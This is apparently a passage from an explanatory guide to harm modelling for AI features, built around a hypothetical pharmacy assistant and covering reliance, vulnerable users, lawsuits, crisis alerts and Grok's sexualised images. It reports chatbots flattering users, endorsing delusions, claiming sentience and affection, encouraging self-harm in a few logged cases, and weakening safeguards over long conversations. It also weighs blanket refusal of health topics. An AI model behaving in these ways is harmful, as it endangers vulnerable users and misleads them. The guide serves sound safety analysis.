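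The pharmacy assistant is closer to the good adviser than to the bad one. If it gets 1% of doses wrong, a customer who asks ten questions has about a 90% chance of never receiving a wrong answer. Even with perfect feedback, most customers would learn that they can stop checking. Feedback on health advice is also rarely clear. If a child doesn't get better, the parent can't easily tell whether the dose was wrong or the illness was worse than it seemed.

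The pharmacy can learn from far more answers than any one customer can. Schlicker and colleagues make the same point about hospitals and developers, which can monitor a system across many patients, while a doctor sees only a few at a time. When the pharmacy discovers an out-of-date dose, it can block the answer and message everyone who received it. If a parent has given one spoonful, a double dose, and plans to give another in six hours, that message could prevent the second.

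### When people ignore right answers

*Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring correct AI output, and it can be more common than over-reliance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors failed to adopt correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, reports that people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been. The same paper cites a review that found under-reliance more common across many kinds of system. People use automation more when it is more reliable, but according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the increase is smaller than the improvement justifies.

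These findings don't contradict the ones on over-reliance, because the same person can ignore good advice and follow bad advice at different times. But they are a reason to avoid remedies that only make people more suspicious. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 99% are right, and a frightening warning makes customers disregard one answer in ten at random. They would avoid 100 × 10% = 10 wrong answers and lose 9,900 × 10% = 990 right ones. That might be worthwhile if the wrong answers were deadly and the right ones trivial, but some of the 990 would be warnings about dangerous mixtures of drugs.

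A remedy therefore has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. To test this, the pharmacy can show test customers a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the remedy, and measure how often they follow each kind. If customers follow both kinds less often with the remedy, they have only become more cautious.

### Losing the skill to check

Over-reliance is a mistake about one answer. Over months or years, people who leave a task to AI may also lose the ability to do it, which researchers call *deskilling*. Then they can no longer catch the AI's mistakes. (People can also come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, which is a separate problem.)

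Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators. People who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but this does little damage because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement, skills they also need to tell whether an answer makes sense. This is a good argument for taking deskilling seriously, but it doesn't show how quickly or how much people lose these skills.

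To measure that, researchers have to test people without AI after they have used it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who had written with a language model still produced less varied ideas after the researchers took the model away, though a loss of variety is not the same as a loss of skill. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 medical students through 12 months of hospital training with AI tools. The study was long enough for skills to change, but it relied on students' own reports of their critical thinking, and people who are losing a skill may not notice.

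Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment suggests that people may lose confidence before they lose accuracy. Among participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer, first judgements stayed just as accurate, but the participants became less sure of them within a single session. A pharmacist who still knows the right dose but no longer trusts that knowledge may let a wrong order through.

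The pharmacy can watch for both problems. Every few months, its pharmacists could check a batch of old orders, some with known errors, without the assistant and say how sure they are of each decision. If they catch fewer errors than they did before they started using the assistant, the pharmacy can no longer count on them to stop the assistant's mistakes.

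## When does a conversation endanger the person using the feature?

A conversation can hurt someone even if every statement in it is true. Suppose two customers ask the pharmacy assistant how to lose five kilos before the summer, and it tells both to count calories, cut out snacks and weigh themselves every morning. One is a 45-year-old man whose doctor has told him to lose weight, and the other is a 15-year-old girl with anorexia. The advice is ordinary for the man, but it gives the girl techniques that would make her illness worse, presented as advice from a pharmacy.

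A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish between these conversations. It can either allow both answers and endanger the girl, or block both and leave the man without help. A better text filter would have the same problem, because the missing information is about the person. A text filter can catch many messages that would be dangerous to anyone, such as encouragement to attempt suicide, but it can't determine whether diet advice is safe for the person asking.

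### The same answer, scored twice

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They put questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in healthcare and finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile.

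The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower and financial advice scored almost the same. For the least vulnerable users, the generic score was about right or slightly too strict. A team that tests its feature only for a typical user will therefore get a fair result for most users but overestimate how safe the feature is for highly vulnerable ones.

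Real users often mention their circumstances, which might allow a model to adapt. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. The scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without seeing the profile. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, and for health questions the top fives had 4.5 facts in common on average.

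That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests people would volunteer the right information. But it relies on what people said they would disclose, and someone with an eating disorder may be hiding it from everyone.

The study's main weakness is that nobody compared the scores from its judge, o3, with those of human experts. A model that has just read about a client's debts and illnesses may mark an answer down because it infers that it should. The drop appeared for all three models and both subjects, but o3 scored all of them, so the consistency doesn't rule out this bias. A drop is plausible, but its size is much less certain.

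The pharmacy can use the same method with a better judge, a pharmacist, who could grade fifty real answers several times, imagining a different customer each time: an adult following a doctor's orders, a teenager with an eating disorder, someone in despair. The pharmacy also knows more than most companies about the people who use its assistant, because its accounts hold dates of birth and prescriptions. But if the girl uses the family account, the assistant may respond as if she were her father.

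### How a conversation turns dangerous

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many of these people came from a support group, and most of the messages were from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers devised 28 labels for the messages and had a language model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the label frequencies describe severe cases, not ordinary use.

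The most direct danger is that a chatbot encourages someone in crisis to harm themselves or gives them harmful instructions. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and checked each by hand. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

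A chatbot can also agree with a *delusion*, a fixed belief that someone holds despite evidence against it. Chatbots tend to flatter users and take their side, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one person that insights like theirs become "multibillion-dollar IP". Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. A friend who knew some physics might have objected early on. In the experiments on persuasive advisers, people learned to discount a bad adviser only after they found out the right answers, and someone who discusses a theory only with a chatbot may never learn them.

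Another danger is *emotional dependence*, when someone relies on a chatbot for affection or support at the expense of other relationships or their own well-being. All 19 users expressed a bond with the chatbot and treated it as sentient at some point. In 18 of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Someone who believes a chatbot loves them has a reason to trust its advice and keep talking to it.

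Product design can make this worse. If a company compares versions of its chatbot by how long people use them, it may choose one that flatters people and declares affection, even if nobody at the company wanted that. In the logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The logs can't show whether companies aim for time spent, and chatbot companies often state that they don't.

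This is a correlation, so affectionate messages may keep people talking, or people who would talk for hours anyway may be more likely to become affectionate. The researchers controlled for how far into the conversation each message came, but that doesn't separate the two explanations. The pharmacy should have little trouble here, because it wants customers to get an answer and leave. That could change if a manager set the assistant a target for minutes per customer.

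### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

Most safety tests consist of one question or a short conversation, but some of the people in these logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on 589 stretches of conversation, each about 20 messages long, selected from the logs of 18 such users. At every user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The replies never became part of the conversation, so each test continued from what the original chatbot had written.

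GPT-5.4 produced delusional content, which includes endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies. GPT-4o did so in 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. The rate in the original logs was 86.2%, but the researchers had selected those stretches because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so GPT-4o's rate on the rerun is a fairer baseline for judging progress. Against that baseline, OpenAI's models improved a great deal, though every model in the test still showed some of the behaviours.

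Larger models weren't reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's delusional content by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that it was sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. That policy concerned an earlier model, GPT-5, so the test doesn't show that the policy failed.

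Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by including more of the original conversation before each excerpt they tested. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Models may copy the tone of earlier messages, so a long history of bad replies produces more of them. Copying seems to explain only part of the effect, because after the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, 100 extra messages were still associated with increases of about four percentage points in delusional content and six in talk of affection. Some of the rise may also come from how conversations were selected, since only long ones had 350 earlier messages to add.

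OpenAI's own results look better. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Both findings can be right. The long-conversation test that OpenAI describes dealt with requests for self-harm instructions, and in *DelusionEval* too, GPT-5.4 helped with harm in fewer than 1% of replies. But it actively discouraged harm in only 63.2%, although some of the remaining replies may not have called for it. A team that tests only for refusals would miss this problem, because a model can still refuse to give instructions after hundreds of messages while it gradually stops urging the person to get help.

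### How many users are in crisis?

In the same post, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 there were more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column assumes that the percentages had not changed by then.

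| Possible sign | Share of users per week | People, of 800 million | People, of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. Multiplying by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, since many people probably appear in more than one week. OpenAI also warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the numbers considerably.

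These figures measure exposure, the number of people for whom a bad reply could be dangerous. They don't count people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that the mental health crisis began before ChatGPT. Any product with 900 million users will have many users in distress. If ChatGPT handled 1% of the people in the second row badly, that would be 13,500 people a week.

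OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% in real conversations, depending on the type of crisis. In difficult conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The two estimates use different baselines, so they needn't match. The clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and a company can't train a model to give the right answer in every crisis when experts disagree this often about what the right answer is.

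### Do chatbots cause these crises?

Nobody has shown how often conversations with chatbots endanger users. A chatbot could start a delusion, strengthen one that was already forming, or merely be something a person uses while becoming ill. Technology has featured in delusions for a long time. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires.

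Their 19 participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who had used one without trouble. The same paper cites a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review is better evidence that clinicians are seeing such cases, but it also lacks a comparison group. *DelusionEval* comes closer to showing cause for the model's side of the conversation, because the researchers changed what the models read. It can't show how the replies would have affected a person.

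There is also good evidence that therapy chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot improved the symptoms of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders significantly more than being on a waiting list did. The trial doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, but for many people the alternative is the waiting list. The paper also cites a survey in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health. The trial's result may not extend to general assistants, since a therapy chatbot might help the girl with anorexia even though the pharmacy assistant makes her worse.

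### A mother's case against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her claims have not been tested at trial.

Setzer began using the app in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and his mental health soon declined severely, according to the complaint as summarised in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He grew attached to a character named Daenerys. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's allegations that he became dependent on the app, slept badly, fell behind at school and grew more depressed. A therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his problems to social media. His parents took his phone away.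 When he found it five days later, he asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her, and he died moments after she said yes, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary for law students.

If this account is accurate, a text filter would have caught almost nothing in that last exchange. In most role play, "yes" is a harmless answer to a question about coming home. Here it became dangerous because of the months of conversation before it and the state the boy was in. The adults who might have recognised the danger had not seen those conversations.

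Much of Garcia's case concerned the app's design. She alleged that the app did not verify users' ages, that characters insisted they were real people, and that some presented themselves as psychologists. The app displayed a small warning that everything the characters say is made up, which she argued was ineffective.

Character Technologies responded that it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide an "engaging and safe" space, according to a news report published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. In court, it argued that the First Amendment to the US constitution protects the characters' output as speech. It also argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply, and that the company had no legal duty to prevent the suicide.

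### Where the courts stand

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including some against Google. She did not find that the app had caused the death, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The claims could therefore treat a missing age check as a defect, but not a character's opinions.

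Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to an unsigned online commentary on the ruling, Garcia and the defendants then settled on confidential terms, so no higher court reviewed the decision and other courts don't have to follow it. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had already warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

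On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar case in June. A state may find it easier to prove that a company misled parents than that a chatbot caused a particular death.

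OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

Dozens of private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI as well, and a court in San Francisco is handling many of their cases together. One plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Another case concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They describe him as a healthy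 boy with no history of mental illness.

These are allegations too, but comparing the cases is useful for harm modelling. A company that knew about the first man's diagnosis could have treated his conversations with more care. If the lawyers' description of Habib is right, nothing but his age would have put him on a list of vulnerable users, and the company could have seen that something was wrong only from his conversations.

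### Refusing too much

If the pharmacy told its assistant to refuse every question about weight loss, overdoses or suicide, the man whose doctor told him to lose weight would get no help, and people in crisis might fare worse. In discussing the chat logs, Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients if the listener responds sensitively.

Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they share with nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She later died. If the chatbot had refused to discuss suicide, she might have turned to a person, or she might have told no one.

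A reply can often be safe for a vulnerable user and still useful to everyone else. Before suggesting any calorie targets, the assistant could ask whether the customer is under 18 or has ever had an eating disorder, and offer a conversation with a pharmacist. This would take the man half a minute. The girl might lie to get the targets, but the assistant would at least have asked her first, and she would still see the offer of a pharmacist.

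### Checking ages

With a reliable age check, the company could have told the two customers apart, but each way of checking has a drawback. If the company asks for a date of birth, a teenager can type in a false one. If it demands identity documents, every adult has to hand them over too. If it estimates age from the way people write, it will treat some adults as children and some children as adults.

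In their complaints against OpenAI, the states accuse the company of doing too little to find out which users are children, and also of collecting children's data. Both criticisms could be fair, but a company that addresses the first by analysing more of a child's messages to estimate their age makes the second problem worse.

Knowing a user's age is only a first step towards protecting them. The charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Age checks also wouldn't identify adults who are at risk, such as a 30-year-old with anorexia.

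### Alerting parents or the police

When a conversation suggests that someone is in danger, the company could alert a person who can reach them. But crises are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 200,000 customers use the pharmacy assistant each week, and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal intent, as on ChatGPT. That makes 300 people. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce:

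- 300 × 90% = 270 correct alerts
- 199,700 × 1% = 1,997 false alerts

Only about 12% of the alerts would be right, and the detector would miss 30 people in danger. The pharmacy could make the detector stricter to reduce false alerts, but it would then miss more people in danger.

False alerts also do harm. A parent may confront a teenager who was researching a school essay, or police may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a novel. Even a correct alert can make things worse if the teenager's parents are part of the problem. Teenagers who know their parents receive alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would be good if they confided in a person instead, but bad otherwise.

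Human reviewers could filter out many of the false alerts, but they would have to read strangers' most private conversations, and do so quickly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. A system can also fail to send an alert when one is needed. A report in October 2026 found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

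OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact. This approach respects privacy better because the user decides in advance who should know. It will probably work least well for people who, like Rottenberg, hide their distress from everyone close to them.

Courts decide whether a company must warn the police. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

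The pharmacy can avoid some of these problems by matching its response to how sure it is. Its detector would flag 2,267 people a week, or more than 320 a day. That is far too many for pharmacists to telephone, and a flag is much too uncertain to justify calling someone's parents. But the assistant could ask each person directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, and show the number of a crisis line. A customer who only wanted to know about paracetamol would lose a few seconds. Anyone who answered yes could speak to a pharmacist straight away, or to the crisis line if the pharmacy was closed.

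## How can a feature that works as designed hurt people who never use it?

The woman whose partner looked up her prescriptions on the family account may never have asked the pharmacy assistant anything. Her partner misused a feature that was working correctly, whereas a chatbot that falsely describes someone or an agent that sends police a tip nobody requested has made a mistake. A feature can also hurt people when thousands of customers use it innocently, each doing so little damage that nobody notices until it adds up.

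### What HARMS adds to STRIDE

*Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) proposes a checklist called HARMS for finding the first kind of harm. The name stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. The Cambridge researchers developed it mainly with domestic abuse in mind and tried it on a smart speaker. The table paraphrases some of their questions and examples. Its last column applies them to the pharmacy assistant, supposing that the pharmacy has added medicine reminders to its family accounts.

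| Heading | What the team asks | Smart speaker | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Could someone use it to send hateful messages or cause a disturbance? | Someone sets alarms for the middle of the night | He sets her reminders for three in the morning |
| Access and infiltration | Can someone gain, share or extend access? | Anyone in the room can buy things through the owner's account | He adds his mother to the account, and she can see everyone's medicines |
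| Restrictions | Can one user reduce what another can do? | Whoever sets it up gives another adult a child's account | He removes her right to order, so she has to ask him for her tablets |
| Manipulation and tampering | Could someone use it to deceive or control another person? | Someone deletes calendar events so that the owner misses appointments | He marks her tablets as taken, so that she thinks she is forgetting things |
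| Surveillance | Can users see what others do or say? | Someone listens in from another room or reads past questions | He reads what she has asked about pregnancy |

The matrix for the pharmacy included only the last of these problems. The other four come from working through the headings, and most of them arise because whoever sets up the account controls it. The pharmacy could fix much of this by giving every adult equal rights, a private history and sole control over their own orders.

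A team using STRIDE might have missed some of these problems. Turk and colleagues compare its headings with those of HARMS and find no counterpart for harassment. The other HARMS headings overlap with STRIDE's, but similar headings can lead a team to look for different things. Under STRIDE's "denial of service", a reviewer would probably check whether the assistant stays up, while under HARMS's "restrictions", the team would ask whether one adult can lock out another. The blog post *Human HARMS*, by Turk, Talas and Hutchings, draws a similar distinction for privacy. Surveillance covers people watching each other, while information disclosure focuses on stored data and leaks.

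STRIDE also found problems that HARMS missed. Someone with technical skill could disconnect the speaker's mute button or hide a camera inside the speaker. The researchers therefore recommend using several methods together.

The comparison is only a demonstration, because the designers of HARMS did both analyses themselves, on a single device. They also slightly overstate the gap when they argue that gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or sanity) doesn't fit well into any part of the older frameworks. Their own STRIDE analysis includes it under repudiation, because a user can hide actions from others. A determined reviewer can therefore find such abuse using STRIDE, though HARMS requires reviewers to look for it.

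HARMS mostly concerns people who share a home, a device or a platform. Image generators can also harm people whose only connection to the user is that the user has a photo of them.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. People could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that in late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. A plain request was enough, so users didn't have to break in or trick the model.

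Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. Some of the women pictured were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that Grok added a bikini to a picture of the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis.

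Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual: the New York Times, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and AI Forensics, whose study Computer Weekly describes.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
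| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| CCDH | The same sample | Sexualised images of children | 101 images, or about 23,000 of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok, 25 December–1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

The two totals for sexualised images are compatible, since the newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so its three million images weren't all illegal. Neither count separated people who had altered their own photos from people whose photos a stranger had altered. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

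The three groups counted images and did not estimate the number of victims. One woman could appear in a single image or in hundreds. The totals also leave out images people made privately. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

On 8 January, X made its first change, limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit photos and undress people. The restriction also didn't address consent, since a user's payment doesn't mean the woman in the photo has agreed.

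A week later, X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The change to Grok's account reduced the public humiliation, but people could still make the images and send them to a victim's friends or employer.

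### What the regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X took appropriate steps to prevent people from seeing illegal content, and whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

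In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom also announced that its staff would test X and Grok from their own accounts. On 14 October it moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. By then it had narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, because X had changed its age checks for pornography, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

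The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services pose to society. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it submitted a special report before launching them.

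None of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In Vergnolle's reading, the reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures protect children who use X, but not a child who has never opened it and whose photo an adult gives to Grok.

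The EU has since banned the practice itself. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, which the law defines as "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Providers need adequate safeguards before they put a system on the market, and face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

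### Questions that would have exposed the harm

A team could have found the problem before launch by asking four questions about the photo tool:

1. *Who is in the material that users give it?* A photo often shows someone other than the user, so the list of stakeholders needs a row for the person in the picture.
2. *What is the cruellest thing a user could ask for in plain words?* Undressing someone is an obvious candidate. Kitson cites research that up to 95% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography. A tester could have tried the request in a minute.
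3. *Where does the result go, and who can remove it?* Grok posted the pictures publicly. One woman replied, "Immediately delete this", which was a plea to someone else to act.
4. *What happens if a million people do it this week?* According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The answers also lead to remedies. The company could have blocked requests to undress real people, kept altered photos private by default, and given the person in a picture a quick way to take it down.

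But the main problem may have been xAI's priorities rather than a lack of foresight. The company had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, according to TechSpot, and Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, managers would have learned little from a harm model, but they would have had to accept the risk in writing, and regulators could now ask who had signed off on it.

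Meta's experience with scam adverts shows that identifying a risk isn't enough to reduce it. Scammers buy adverts from Meta, and some use AI-generated videos of public figures to promote fake investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that this risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments, even though it had been identified. Meta can still contest the finding.

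### Small harms that add up

The scam adverts also show how a small risk per view can harm many people. They got billions of views in the EU, and most people who saw one presumably scrolled past. Even if only one view in a million led to a loss, each billion views would cause a thousand losses.

Each scam victim has a loss to report, but other harms are too small to notice in any single use. Suppose the pharmacy's lawyers have the assistant end every answer about a minor complaint with advice to see a doctor. Of the 200,000 customers who use it each week, 2% book a ten-minute appointment that they don't need. Those 4,000 appointments take up about 667 hours of doctors' time a week. Other patients wait longer, including some with serious illnesses who have never used the app.

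A harm model built around one user would leave out the longer queue to see a doctor. For a customer who asks about a rash, seeing a doctor is cautious advice that takes an hour at most to follow, and a pharmacist grading the answers one by one would mark each of them safe. The harm falls on people outside the conversation, and no single customer causes it, because the queue would be almost as long if any one of them had stayed away. To find the harm, the team has to multiply the effect of a typical use by the number of uses and ask who has to deal with the result.

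Multiplying the harm to an early user by the number of later users can miss harms that appear only after wide adoption. For example, the harm to people whose photos lack Content Credentials appears only once most photos carry them, so the multiplication would give zero. To find harms like this, a team has to imagine the feature after nearly everyone has adopted it.

Repetition can have a similar effect on a single person. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission's finding is also preliminary. A moderator who watched any one of the videos might find nothing wrong with it.

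### AI music and the supply of information

Someone who uses AI to make a birthday song does no noticeable harm to musicians. If millions of people upload such songs, musicians may lose income, but the number of uploads would be a poor guide to how much.

Suppose half of the new tracks on a streaming service are AI-generated but get only 4% of all plays. If the service divides a fixed pot of money by share of plays, human musicians lose £4 of every £100, not £50.

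The service would also need to know who is listening. Suppose fraudsters generate three-quarters of those plays, using software that plays the tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. Then £3 goes to fraudsters and £1 to tracks that people chose to hear. Detecting the fake plays would recover most of the money without removing any music that people want.

Even with a low share of plays, the tracks could still do harm. They might get many more listeners if the service began to recommend them, and a new musician would have to stand out among far more uploads.

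Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe what could happen if people got all their information from chatbots. A user who gets a quick answer has no reason to visit the website it came from. The website then loses advertising income, subscriptions or donations, and its owners may publish less or stop. Eventually the chatbots have less information to draw on, which hurts their users too.

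Publishers put up with search engines because search engines sent them visitors, but Sadeddine and colleagues see no comparable exchange with chatbots. AI companies can pay publishers instead. The paper cites a deal between OpenAI and News Corp estimated to be worth $250 million over five years, but points out that bloggers and small newspapers can't negotiate a deal with every AI company.

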